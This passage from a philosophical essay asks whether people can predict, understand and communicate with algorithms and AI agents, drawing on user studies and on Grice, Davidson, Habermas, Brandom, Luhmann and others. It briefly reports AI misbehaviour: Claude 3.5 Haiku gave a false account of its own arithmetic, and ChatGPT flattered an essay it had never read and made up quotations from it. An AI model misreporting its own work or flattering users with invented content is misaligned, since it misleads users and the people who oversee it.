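- It is aligned, meaning that it applies the idea as the person would. Ranking by date is aligned because the person and the algorithm go by the same dates. The researchers produced a misaligned version of the likes ranking by randomly swapping the positions of some posts.

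Participants were right 85 per cent of the time for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54 per cent of the time for the other twenty. Accuracy was 79.6 per cent for the hardest of the five and 61.6 per cent for the easiest of the twenty, so the two groups did not overlap. Meeting only one or two of the criteria brought no statistically significant benefit.

Two of the five predictable algorithms used GPT-4o, a large language model, to score each post for writing quality or for how factual its presentation was. Participants did not know how the model computed its scores, but they had learned at school to recognise good writing, and the scores mostly matched their judgement. A simple program is easy to predict only for someone who knows or can guess what it does. A pronoun counter takes only a few lines of code, and anyone who knew its rule could apply it almost perfectly. But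 participants had to discover the rule from a list of political posts, and their accuracy was no better than about 60 per cent.

Participants' descriptions of the algorithms support this. When an algorithm met all three criteria, 61 per cent of participants described it correctly or almost correctly, compared with less than 1 per cent for the other algorithms. Participants who gave a completely correct description then got 97.5 per cent of their predictions right, so people who knew the rule rarely had trouble applying it.

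"If and only if" is a strong claim, and I think the gap between 85 and 54 per cent makes it look better supported than it is.

The alignment criterion nearly guarantees the result, since anyone who has found the right idea will correctly predict an algorithm that applies it as they would. The researchers themselves also classified the algorithms and chose clear examples. After an earlier version of the study, they dropped an algorithm based on the ratio of likes to views, which people had predicted better than the theory allowed. Commercial feeds are probably harder to predict than most of the algorithms that people predicted successfully in this experiment, because they usually combine many signals, adapt to each user and change over time.

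### Folk theories

People who cannot work out the rule a system follows tend to make one up. Researchers call such informal, incomplete beliefs folk theories. Social media users, for example, have theorised that feeds hold back posts from people with certain identities, and they share such theories with one another.

In the experiment, 44 per cent of participants whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other signs of engagement believed that it used them. More than 50 participants said they started with a simple idea and added features after getting practice questions wrong. One participant's final theory combined views, reposts, dates and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Participants with theories like this rarely specified how the features combined. Some combination would fit almost any ranking, so the theory is hard to disprove and nearly useless for choosing between two new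 posts. The belief that a feed shows whatever the platform wants people to see has the same weakness. Popowski and colleagues suspect that such loose theories make people overconfident because they are never tested as a whole.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate their understanding of much simpler things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of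 mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English encourages this confusion. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses radio waves. In *Running on Empty?*, Keil argues that people get by with a sense of causal patterns far above the level of mechanisms and with ways of judging which experts to rely on.

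People therefore overrate their grasp of mechanisms most. Someone who wrongly believes they could explain how a refrigerator works may still predict very well what it will do. People overestimate their knowledge of procedures less, which suggests that they judge their practical abilities more accurately.

### Predicting language models

People can also mispredict what language models will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) gave 300 people nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35 per cent chance of tripling the stake. They predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10 per cent.

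In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individual participants also tended to expect the model to share their own preferences. A newer model might behave more like the average person, but that would not fix this second mistake, because people who expect different answers from the same model cannot all be right. Participants with more experience of such systems did not predict more accurately.

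In a later experiment, 300 other people predicted the choices of fellow participants. They projected their own preferences about as strongly, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. Assuming that others are like oneself is a reasonable shortcut for predicting people, because people are often alike.

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that the same assumption can make a better machine do more harm. Suppose that a machine's choice differs from the user's ideal choice by *b*, and that her loss is *b*². She expects the machine to be more human than it is, so she expects a difference of only *rb*, where *r* is between 0 and 1, and a loss of *r*²*b*². Suppose also that *r* is one half, and that she would lose 3 by making a rough guess herself. If *b* is 4, she expects to lose 4 by using the machine, so she makes her own guess. The company then improves the machine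 until *b* is 3. She now expects to lose 2.25 and lets the machine choose, but she actually loses 9, which is 6 more than before the improvement.

A model's explanations may raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. Some explanations misled people with a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

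It is also hard to tell from a model's successes where it will fail. He and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in which people were good at guessing from a person's performance on one task how that person would do on another, but poor at guessing this for a language model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example of why. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one, but language models have often passed one test of a concept and failed another that people would find easy.

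People's judgements of difficulty can still help predict when a model will be right. *SciPredict* (2026) compared how well people and language models predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on experiments that people had rated as easier to predict, but the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) likewise found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of completing a task. Perhaps some experiments are hard for anyone to predict, for example because the description leaves out something important, and people can recognise this kind of difficulty. They have less evidence to judge by when a task is easy for them but hard for a model.

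### Does successful prediction count as understanding?

The commuter who has used the booking agent every week for a year can predict the kind of ticket it will buy, and she may feel that she understands it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) warns that people can get this feeling after weeks of using an assistant, even if they have noticed only superficial patterns and can't work out what went wrong when it does something unexpected. The paper argues this rather than showing it experimentally, but some of Popowski and colleagues' participants did predict successfully from superficial patterns.

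One woman predicted that the post with fewer words would rank higher and was right 87 per cent of the time, although her algorithm combined likes, reposts and views. Two people whose algorithm counted pronouns achieved near-perfect scores by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower. Length and age happened to correlate with the rankings of those posts. In a follow-up study, the researchers chose posts without such coincidences, and accuracy fell. Another participant recognised that an algorithm ranked by toxicity, so she would not have depended on a coincidence. Neither woman knew anything about the software's internal workings, but the one who recognised the toxicity ranking understood what the software was doing.

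"What if" questions can reveal this difference before conditions change. Suppose someone removed the insults from a post but kept it the same length. The person who had recognised toxicity would expect the post to move, and the person relying on length would not. When the new question was close to the old one, as when "Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?", Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 82 per cent of the time even without an explanation. But when the new question overturned an assumption, for example by replacing the king of France with a president, they were right only 36 per cent of the time without an explanation and 40 per cent with one, both worse than tossing a coin. Many had assumed that the model would repeat its earlier answer, which takes little understanding of the model.

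Dennett makes a similar point with imaginary Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone. They foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But if they do not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern and do not know which details mattered.

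Rare cases are harder to predict, even for someone who has the right general idea of what the software does. Popowski and colleagues compared only posts from opposite ends of a ranking, so we can infer little about borderline ones from their accuracy figures. Someone who browses for entertainment may only need to know that a feed favours popular posts and pushes down inappropriate ones. But someone who writes about past self-harm to reach others in recovery needs to know exactly what the software treats as inappropriate. The software's mistakes are cases where it departs from the general idea, so predicting them often takes some knowledge of how it works.

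## Why might communication need understanding on both sides?

A commuter can predict the booking agent perfectly without having reached any understanding with it, just as she can predict when her kettle will boil. Several theories of language try to identify what two parties need, beyond prediction, to communicate. The theories differ, but each requires something of both parties, and it is not obvious that software can supply it.

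### Intentions that a hearer should recognise

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) contrasted two uses of the word "mean", as in "Those spots mean measles" and "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". If the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles, but the three rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake. Grice wanted to explain what gives the rings this second kind of meaning.

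Communication takes more than trying to make someone believe something, even when the attempt is open. A man who leaves another person's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to suspect its owner, but he does not mean anything by the handkerchief. A child who feels faint may openly let its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help, but Grice did not count this as telling her anything.

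Grice found the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Suppose someone shows Mr X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man. Mr X will become suspicious whatever he thinks the person intends, just as he would if he found the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene will convince him only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. On Grice's account, someone means something when they intend to affect an audience and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. This also applies to requests. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but only the wave means anything, because it works by getting the driver to see what the policeman wants.

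The traveller's instruction to the booking agent could be like either. Grice thought a speaker must assume there is some chance that the hearer will respond partly because they recognise the speaker's intention. A traveller who regards the agent as an elaborate ticket machine doesn't assume this, so when they type "Lyon, Friday, as cheaply as possible" they are operating a control and, in Grice's sense, mean nothing by it. Another traveller, who thinks the software can recognise what people want, may type the same words and mean something by them, even if that belief is false. This result is odd, but it seems to follow from Grice's view.

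The agent's messages raise a different problem. The agent might write, "This ticket has three changes and no refund." Grice noticed a similar difficulty with traffic lights. A red light means that traffic is to stop, but it would be unnatural to say that anybody in particular meant this when the light changed. Grice still thought its meaning involved "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". That seems right for notices and forms, because somebody decided in advance what they would be for. Somebody at the booking company may likewise have written a standard message for the filter to display when it rejects a fare. But nobody at the company had the Lyon ticket in mind or chose the agent's sentence about it. The traveller can still read the sentence correctly, because its words mean what English speakers generally use them to mean, but there may be no speaker who meant it.

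Grice's definition sounds more demanding than he intended. He denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he allowed for intentions without any conscious plan. He needed to allow for them because almost everyone would agree that a toddler who says "milk" is asking for milk, though she probably isn't thinking about whether her mother recognizes her intentions. Her intention shows in what she does next, such as saying it louder, pointing at the fridge and pushing away the juice.

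Agents built on current models can do some of this. If the traveller mistakes a question about refunds for an advertisement, the agent can explain that it needs an answer before it can book. Grice left aside the puzzles about intending, so his paper does not settle whether this persistence amounts to an intention. Anyone who accepts Dennett's view that a system really has beliefs if attributing them reliably predicts its behaviour has a reason to call it one.

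### A child, an adult and a table

The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed with Grice that speakers must intend their hearers to interpret them in a certain way. He also wanted to know what makes a word or thought be about one thing rather than another. *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001) describes a child whom adults reward for saying "table" when a table is in view. Soon the child says the word whenever it sees a table. But the child is also responding to the light that reaches its eyes and to the activity of its nerve endings. These causes are closer to the child's response than the table is, and more dependable, since the right stimulation would produce the word even with no table there.

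Davidson argued that nothing about the child alone can settle which of these causes the word is about. The answer depends on an adult who finds both the tables and the child's utterances similar to one another. One line runs from the child to the table, another from the adult to the table, and a third between the child and the adult. The word is about whatever lies where the first two lines meet. Davidson called this triangulation. He accepted that a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone all his life would therefore have no language and no thoughts, a drastic consequence that Montminy examines.

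Ludwig points out in *Triangulation Triangulated* that Davidson also used the triangle to explain how anyone gets the idea of objective truth. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and is surprised to find the pocket empty, realises that his belief was false. Davidson held that a creature has beliefs only if it can be surprised in this way, and that it learns the difference between what it believes and what is true by communicating with others. By analogy, someone bolted to the ground can see in which direction an object lies but needs a second viewpoint to work out how far away it is. The analogy does not prove the point, and Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that communication is the only source of the idea of objective truth. Without that step, his argument cannot rule out a creature, or a machine, that acquires the idea in some other way.

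Triangulation raises the question of whether the booking agent's output about the 9:14 to Lyon refers to a train or to an entry in the railway's database. Nobody can tell while the database is accurate. But suppose the railway cancels the train without updating its database, and the traveller reports from an empty platform that there is no train. One agent might keep replying that the 9:14 is on time. A better one would treat the timetable as mistaken, look for other evidence, correct its record and book the next train. It would be adjusting both to the traveller and to the train's absence. It would even have something like the contrast in the coin example between what its record contained and what was the case.

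Davidson replied to claims of this kind with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who does not know how the missile works may have no better explanation of its movements than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that it can. He wrote that this explanation is still wrong, since the missile moves as it does only because its designers had that desire and those beliefs. He added that the missile lacks the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

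Neither point works as well against an agent built on a trained model. Its range of behaviour is wide, and none of its designers believed the 9:14 was missing. Their purposes explain why a booking agent exists, but not why it stopped relying on the timetable on Friday morning. Someone who thinks the agent merely imitates belief needs a better reason than those that rule out beliefs in the missile's case.

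### Standing behind a claim

Habermas held that hearers understand an utterance when they know what would make it acceptable. A speaker who seriously tells someone something claims that it is true, that saying it is right by norms they share, and that she is sincere, which Habermas called validity claims. In *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, he argued that speaker and hearer both suppose they could justify their claims if necessary.

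Communication might need understanding on both sides because people act on what others tell them. In his essay for Sheehan and Sosna's *The Boundaries of Humanity* (1991), the computer scientist Terry Winograd quotes Habermas as saying that the success of an utterance depends on whether the speaker takes on an obligation that the hearer can count on. Winograd argues that even "The patient is eating" has no truth conditions that hold in every situation. A nurse who says it also commits to explaining, if a doctor asks, whether two spoonfuls of soup count.

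Suppose the agent reports, "I have bought the cheapest ticket." If the traveller doubts this, the agent can list every fare it found, probably faster than a clerk could. If the traveller asks what right it had to buy a non-refundable ticket, the agent can quote the instruction. Sincerity is harder to check, even between people. Habermas thought speakers show it by acting consistently with what they have said, not by giving arguments.

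It is not clear what an insincere machine would be. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, but calling the account insincere would imply that the model had a different view and was hiding it. Part of the difficulty lies in Habermas's theory. Joseph Heath observes in *What is a Validity Claim?* (1998) that Habermas never defined a validity claim precisely, and said only that truth is one and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it. A precise definition would help, since the dispute is about whether software can make such a claim or can only produce a sentence that people normally use to make one.

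Organisations make claims without having a single mind. Perhaps nobody at a railway company believes, or has even read, every line of its timetable, but passengers hold the company to it. A company can also be insincere, for instance by advertising a train that its managers have already decided not to run. If a company can stand behind a claim without having a single mind that believes it, it seems unfair to require a booking agent to have one.

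Passengers who challenge a timetable can reach employees who can correct it and pay refunds, while a traveller who challenges a booking company's software agent gets more text from the same software. If that text is unsatisfactory, the traveller will complain to the company, which suggests that the company was vouching for the claim and using the agent to make it.

### Keeping score

The American philosopher Robert Brandom made commitment central to his account of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" at red things as reliably as any person. But it does not take the squawk to imply that the thing is coloured, or to rule out that it is green. A person who asserts that something is red is committed to these consequences. She also licenses others to repeat the claim and becomes responsible for defending it if challenged. Brandom described conversation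 as a kind of scorekeeping in which each participant tracks what everyone is committed to and whether they are entitled to it.

If the booking agent describes a ticket as refundable, the traveller can add to the score that the money will come back if the meeting in Lyon moves. If the next message mentions a no-refund fare, the traveller can object that the two statements can't both be true. An agent that logs its statements, checks new ones against the log and withdraws those that conflict is also doing a fair amount of scorekeeping, and certainly more than the parrot does.

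Having commitments also requires other people to keep track of them. Brandom's example is taking the queen's shilling in the eighteenth century. A man who accepted this coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, even if he was drunk and had no idea what the coin meant. He was committed because of what others were now entitled to do to him. On this theory, being made of silicon doesn't prevent a machine from having commitments, and if people generally held automated booking agents to their word, the agents might have some.

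People may already be taking small steps in that direction. Coeckelbergh (2020), in *Using Philosophy of Language in Philosophy of Technology*, argues that someone who addresses a robot as "you" instead of "it" sets up a quasi-personal relation with it. But changing a pronoun requires no sacrifice, whereas the recruit had to go to war. If an agent broke its word, the traveller could stop believing it. That is a serious penalty for a person who needs to be believed, but it is unclear what an agent's bad reputation would attach to. It could attach to the log of the conversation or to the model, but the model may be serving thousands of other customers at the same time, and the company may replace it next month.

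### Can a computer make a promise?

Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a well-known early program that followed English instructions about toy blocks, and later became a critic of such work. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that people use language mainly to coordinate action by making commitments. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) illustrates this with a ride-hailing app, where "pick me up" is a request and "driver arriving" is a promise. The promise is useful because it lets the passenger stop looking for another car.

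Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, sets out the moves in a conversation where one person asks another to do something. The request has certain conditions of satisfaction, and the other person can promise to meet them, decline, or make a counter-offer. If they promise, they later report that the job is done, and the person who asked either declares that they are satisfied or rejects the report, which leaves the promise open. The conversation is complete when neither is waiting for the other to do anything.

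In the Lyon case, the traveller made a request and the agent reported a purchase without first making an offer. The traveller would like to reject the report, but the money has already been spent. The agent could have made a counter-offer, such as "A direct train costs forty euros more, would you prefer that?" Winograd held that conditions of satisfaction exist only in the parties' interpretations, so the two sides can differ about them even if the request was clearly worded.

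Software can produce every one of these moves, but Winograd and Flores denied that it could really make them. *Creativity and Commitment*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, quotes them as writing that a computer "can never enter into a commitment", although it can convey the commitments of its designers. Part of their case concerned what programs could do. DOCTOR, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist, matched sentences against patterns its programmer had prepared. If someone typed "I am swallowing poison", it would ask how long they had been swallowing poison. They did not expect learning to solve the problem, because a learning program only adjusted weights within a structure that people had already fixed.

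This part of the argument no longer holds up well. Training a language model still means adjusting weights within a fixed structure, but a current model usually responds to the same sentence by urging the person to get emergency help. Winograd conceded in his 1991 essay that the criticism might not apply to systems that develop through experience, though he thought the neural networks of the time explained very little.

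The rest of the case does not depend on how good the software is. Winograd and Flores thought that people treat one another as responsible beings, and that the ability to make commitments and answer for them is an essential part of being human. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) takes up their view that computers are tools that express the intentions and commitments of designers and users. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program connected to a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. The program has not changed, so whether it is playing chess depends on what people are using it for.

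The same is true of human gestures. A raised hand can be a vote, a greeting or a bid, depending on the surrounding practice, but someone who raises a hand at an auction has still made a bid. The chess example shows that a program could not make a promise outside a human practice, but a person could not do so either.

Winograd came close to identifying a weakness in the idea that software conveys its designers' commitments. His essay in Sheehan and Sosna's collection compares bureaucracies with expert systems, which applied rules gathered from specialists. The person who writes a rule cannot be committed to its consequences in situations she cannot foresee, and the person who applies it is not committed to how someone else wrote it. "The result belongs to no one," he concluded. A trained model may not even have a rule that somebody wrote.

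With a paper form, it is usually clear whose commitment is being conveyed. Winograd counted a doctor who writes a treatment request on a patient's form as in conversation with the nurse who carries it out, even if the two never meet. The doctor chose that treatment for that patient. When the agent bought the traveller's ticket, nobody had chosen the three changes of train, so it is hard to say whose commitment the agent conveyed. The best candidate is the company's general commitment to stand by whatever its agent buys, if it has made one.

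### Ability and standing

Some of these conditions concern a speaker's abilities. A more capable machine could keep better track of the world it shares with its users, notice misunderstandings sooner, give better evidence and contradict itself less often. Other conditions concern a speaker's standing, meaning what other people are entitled to expect of it and do to it. Training alone cannot give an agent standing, because becoming more capable does not by itself change what others are entitled to expect or do.

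Either ability or standing can exist without the other. A bright ten-year-old may understand a promise to pay 500 euros, but no sensible shop would rely on it. A railway company has no single mind with which to understand a promise, yet people rely on its promises every day. The child will eventually gain standing by reaching a set age, without having to learn anything new. A society could also decide to give standing to booking agents, for example by requiring each one to have a fund for compensating people when it fails to keep a promise.

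A machine can behave more and more as if it had Grice's intentions and Habermas's sincerity, and people can decide to treat it as if it did, but many philosophers would say that whether it really has them is a further question. For example, a compensation fund would protect the traveller without making the agent sincere. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the problem by defining communication without reference to what either party has in mind.

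### Other people's brains

None of the theories in this section requires one speaker to know how the other works inside. In Grice's theory, the hearer has to recognise an intention, and in Habermas's, the hearer has to know what would justify a claim. Brandom's scorekeeper has to know which claims follow from others. Winograd pointed out that his diagram of requests and promises does not model anyone's mental state.

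Davidson wrote that people do not observe the activity of each other's nerve endings, and that if they did, they might be unable to say what the patterns had in common except that tables produced them. When he was three, his mother kept a record of the language he spoke, which nobody else in the family spoke. They understood each other without needing the same vocabulary or any neuroscience.

On these theories, as on Gadamer's, the opacity of a trained model is therefore not enough to rule out an understanding with it.

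The comparison with brains may be too generous to machines in one way. Davidson's triangle works because the adult and the child find the same things similar. He thought people could never learn anything unless they were born with some tendency to group things in particular ways. Humans share enough of these tendencies that they usually don't need to know anything about each other's neurons to communicate. A trained model may group things quite differently and still agree with people most of the time, as the classifier that relied on snow could on its training photographs of wolves.

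A photograph of a wolf on grass would have exposed the difference. A mother might discover in a similar way that her son's word for dogs also covers cows. But she has a good idea what mistakes a child is likely to make, and she can correct them as they come up. People may not know which photograph to try with a trained model.

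## How could people communicate with something that does not understand them?

If a boy uses his word for dogs to mean cows as well, his mother may talk with him about dogs for weeks before she finds out. If communicating means having the same thing in mind, some of those conversations failed without either of them noticing. Niklas Luhmann thought that people never have quite the same thing in mind but communicate anyway. If he was right, a machine with nothing in mind at all might be able to take part in communication.

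### Communication without shared thoughts

In many theories, communication succeeds if a listener recovers at least part of the thought that a speaker put into words. Luhmann started from the listener instead, as the sociologist Elena Esposito explains in *Artificial Communication?* (2017). For him, communication takes place when somebody realises that someone else has said something, so a book that nobody reads communicates nothing, however clear it is.

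Luhmann described communication as a combination of three selections, which the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio sets out in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026):

- Information is what someone singles out as worth conveying, from everything they could have mentioned.
- Utterance is the way they convey it, including the words and tone they choose.
- Understanding is the receiver's part. She separates what someone is telling her from the fact that they are telling her, and interprets it in the light of what she already expects.

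Suppose a platform guard tells a passenger, "The 9:14 is running late." He could have talked about the weather instead, or put the delay more politely. The passenger may conclude that she has time for coffee, or that the guard is tired of people asking. Either way the communication is complete, even if he only wanted her to leave. If she had instead noticed the empty track, she would have learned about the delay without any communication.

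On Luhmann's definition, even a complete misunderstanding can count as communication. In one of Esposito's examples, someone waves a hand to chase away a fly, and an onlooker thinks they are saying goodbye. Grice would say the person meant nothing by the wave, but for Luhmann communication has taken place, and it may have consequences if the onlooker later mentions the goodbye to others. In another example, a reader mistakes a shopping list by the poet Eugenio Montale for a poem and writes a commentary on it.

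Communication still needs people who think, because somebody has to pay attention. But their thoughts are not part of the communication, since nobody has access to anyone else's. Luhmann's "understanding" therefore requires much less than the agreement Gadamer and Habermas had in mind. One person can achieve it alone, even while rejecting everything she has heard.

### The card index and the search engine

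The supposed senders in these examples are people, but in 1981 Luhmann published an article about communicating with his card index, which he had built up and densely cross-referenced over decades. A query could lead him through the references to a combination of notes that he had never thought of, and Esposito points out that this answer did not exist until he asked. Finding a forgotten note would not have counted as communication, because he would only have been rereading his own thoughts.

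A watch also gives people information they lack, but nobody communicates with a watch. Esposito explains the difference with what sociologists call double contingency. In a conversation, each person could do any number of things and chooses in view of what the other does, and both know this. All working watches show the same time, whoever looks at them. If a watch becomes unpredictable, people conclude that it is broken, and they don't get angry with it for being late.

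Robotic toys come closer, because they react to the child. Esposito compares them to mirrors, in which the child sees her own moods and ideas from a new angle but never sees anyone else's. Esposito thinks learning algorithms do more, because they confront users with other people's perspectives. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, ranked a page by the links pointing to it rather than by its content, and gave more weight to links from pages that themselves ranked highly. The people who made those links had their own reasons and knew nothing about the person now searching, but their combined choices produce an answer to that person's question.

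In 2017 Esposito left open whether to call this communication or find another word for it. By *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she had concluded that algorithms such as ChatGPT take part in communication without understanding any of it. People write the texts used to train the system, help to tune its behaviour and give feedback on its answers. The system turns all this into a reply that fits one user's request, often putting the matter in a way nobody has before. Esposito therefore argues that the user is communicating with the algorithm itself, not with the people who wrote the training texts.

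Users create the information they get from the exchange. A traveller who reads "This ticket has three changes and no refund" may decide to buy insurance, though nobody at the booking company had thought of that. The fact that no speaker meant this sentence is a problem for Grice's theory but not for Esposito, because the traveller could not have had access to a speaker's thoughts anyway.

### Explaining without showing the works

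Esposito concludes that the opacity of a trained model makes no difference to whether people can get explanations from it. When people explain a decision, they don't describe their neurons, and their explanation often comes from a different process than the decision did. In *Transparency versus explanation* (2021), she quotes Luhmann's description of explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning that they put something in a new way that the listener can do more with. Because explaining is an act of communication, a machine should say whatever helps the person asking, which will differ from one person to the next, and it need not reveal how it works.

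That seems too strong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 to get 95 was a reformulation that any pupil could use, but it did not describe the calculation the model had performed. Esposito wants explanations to give people some control over machines, and they can't do that unless they are true in at least one respect.

One of Esposito's own examples is an algorithm, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because it took no account of the intensive care they were already getting. Suppose it had explained the low risk score of a patient with asthma by her age and normal temperature. Her doctor might have found this sensible and sent her home. If it had mentioned that asthma lowered the score, the doctor would have known at once that something was wrong. Neither explanation describes the algorithm's calculations,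 so Esposito is right that a good explanation can leave them out, but it has to name what actually made a difference to the result. To check that it does, somebody must go beyond the conversation, for instance by deleting asthma from the patient's record and running the program again.

### What does a credit score of 550 mean?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), also think people can make sense of a machine without reading its inner states, but their reasons have little to do with the receiver. In their main example, Lucie applies for a mortgage. An AI system named SmartCredit gives her a score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and the bank turns her down. The bank tells her the number represents her creditworthiness, and she wants to know what makes it mean that.

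The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. She points to the number 13,483 in the middle and asks what it represents about her, but nobody can tell her. Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place. They think the meaning of a word or a number depends largely on its history and surroundings, much as a banknote's value depends on what people do with banknotes. Someone could examine a banknote down to its molecules without finding what makes it valuable.

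The idea comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name their baby Richard Feynman, other people pick up the name from them, and it spreads. Years later, someone who knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist can use the name to talk about him. A chain of uses leading back to the baby connects the speaker to Feynman, and examining the speaker's brain would not reveal it.

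SmartCredit took no part in naming anything and has no intention of using a word as others do, so neither can explain what its outputs are about. Cappelen and Dever propose that its training does this instead. The programmers took millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and adjusted the network until its scores came close to theirs. With different data, the same network might have learned to predict people's favourite films. On this view, 550 is about creditworthiness because the programmers trained the network to match creditworthiness.

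This allows Lucie to be wrong about the number in a way that Luhmann's definition does not capture. If she took 550 for her place in a queue, communication in his sense would be complete because she would have understood something, but Cappelen and Dever can add that she misread the number.

A system's history does not always settle what its output means. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of past borrowers as high or low risk, and mistakenly marks three reliable ones, A, B and C, as high risk. Did SmartCredit, trained on these labels, learn to detect people who are high risk, or people who are either high risk or one of A, B and C? The answer depends on whether the output's meaning is determined by what Pat intended or by what the labelled cases actually had in common.

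The rule for scoring mistakes during training can also affect what a system's output means. Suppose a borrower really is high risk, and the system gave this a probability *p*. Under one common rule, the Brier score, the penalty in Cappelen and Dever's example is 2(1 − *p*)². If *p* is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the penalty is 1.996 instead of 1.960, an increase of less than 2 per cent. Under another rule, log-loss, the penalty is minus the base-10 logarithm of *p*, which rises by half, from 2 to 3. Log-loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Two systems trained on the same cases under different rules might treat an unusual group, such as bitcoin speculators, quite differently, and it would be unclear whether "high risk" meant the same in both. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the interpretation that gives the people who use a system the most knowledge.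 Those people therefore help settle what the output means, but they do so as a group with a stake in getting things right, and an individual may not read a number however they like.

Systems that keep learning are even harder to interpret. A cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories might become better than doctors at finding cancer. If "cancer" covers several different conditions, the detector might start to track only one of them, or it might drift towards a pattern in the blood that has no medical interest. The screen would show the same word in every case. Cappelen and Dever admit that Kripke's model gives no simple answer here, and they find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people decide on one.

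Cappelen and Dever see a problem with ignoring what outputs mean and treating them only as evidence, as a doctor treats spots as evidence of measles. It is often unclear what an output is evidence of. A program that recognises stop signs can fail when a photograph is changed in ways no person would notice, so it may be responding to some complicated property that merely happened to go with stop signs in its training pictures. The wolf classifier's label "wolf" was good evidence of snow. But if training fixes meaning, the label still meant "wolf", so the program was wrong about a husky in the snow. Someone who wants to repair the program needs to know both what the label was evidence of and what it meant.

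Cappelen and Dever's account does not help Lucie get a mortgage. They acknowledge that it shows, at most, how SmartCredit can say that she is high risk, not why it says so.

### What makes an answer correct?

Chatbots produce ordinary sentences, so we may not need to search their training history for what those sentences mean. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that when a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its usual English meaning and is true. They consider meaning "a low bar", since the social conventions of English are enough to give a sentence meaning and the chatbot doesn't need a mind or intentions.

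They stress that critics of chatbots need this as much as enthusiasts do. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text, and later quoted lines she had never written. Each of these messages was a successful communication in Luhmann's sense, since Guinzburg took it as a response to her work and wrote back. A critic who says the quotations were fabricated has to take ChatGPT's words in their ordinary meaning and compare them with the essays.

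Fenoglio makes a similar complaint against Luhmann and Esposito. He argues that they explain how a machine's sentence can enter into communication, but not why some answers are correct or justified and others are not. The complaint is fair, although Luhmann left the question out on purpose. A sociologist has good reason to study false messages alongside true ones, because both have consequences. But someone who needs to know whether a ticket is refundable also has to ask whether the answer is correct.

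Fenoglio fills the gap with Wittgenstein's idea that meaning lies in shared practices and with Brandom's account of commitments. He calls the result asymmetric communication. The machine supplies sentences, and everything that makes them right or wrong comes from people. Three conditions define it:

- Only the receiver enforces correctness. People judge whether an output is accurate or appropriate, by standards from practices in which the machine has no part.
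- Only people are accountable. If someone acts on an output, the consequences fall on those who endorsed it and put the system to use.
- An output has standing only if people take it up. If nobody reads it, it has none. If somebody reads and rejects it, it counts as a rejected move.

For Fenoglio, the standards of correctness belong to a community and not to a single user, so if the agent names the wrong platform, the answer is wrong even if the traveller believes it. It is less clear that only receivers enforce these standards, since an agent can check its draft against the timetable and correct the platform before anyone sees it. Fenoglio could answer that people chose the timetable as the standard, but people also pass their standards on to apprentices, who may then enforce them perfectly well. Others can hold the apprentice to account but not the agent, so the argument depends mostly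 on accountability.

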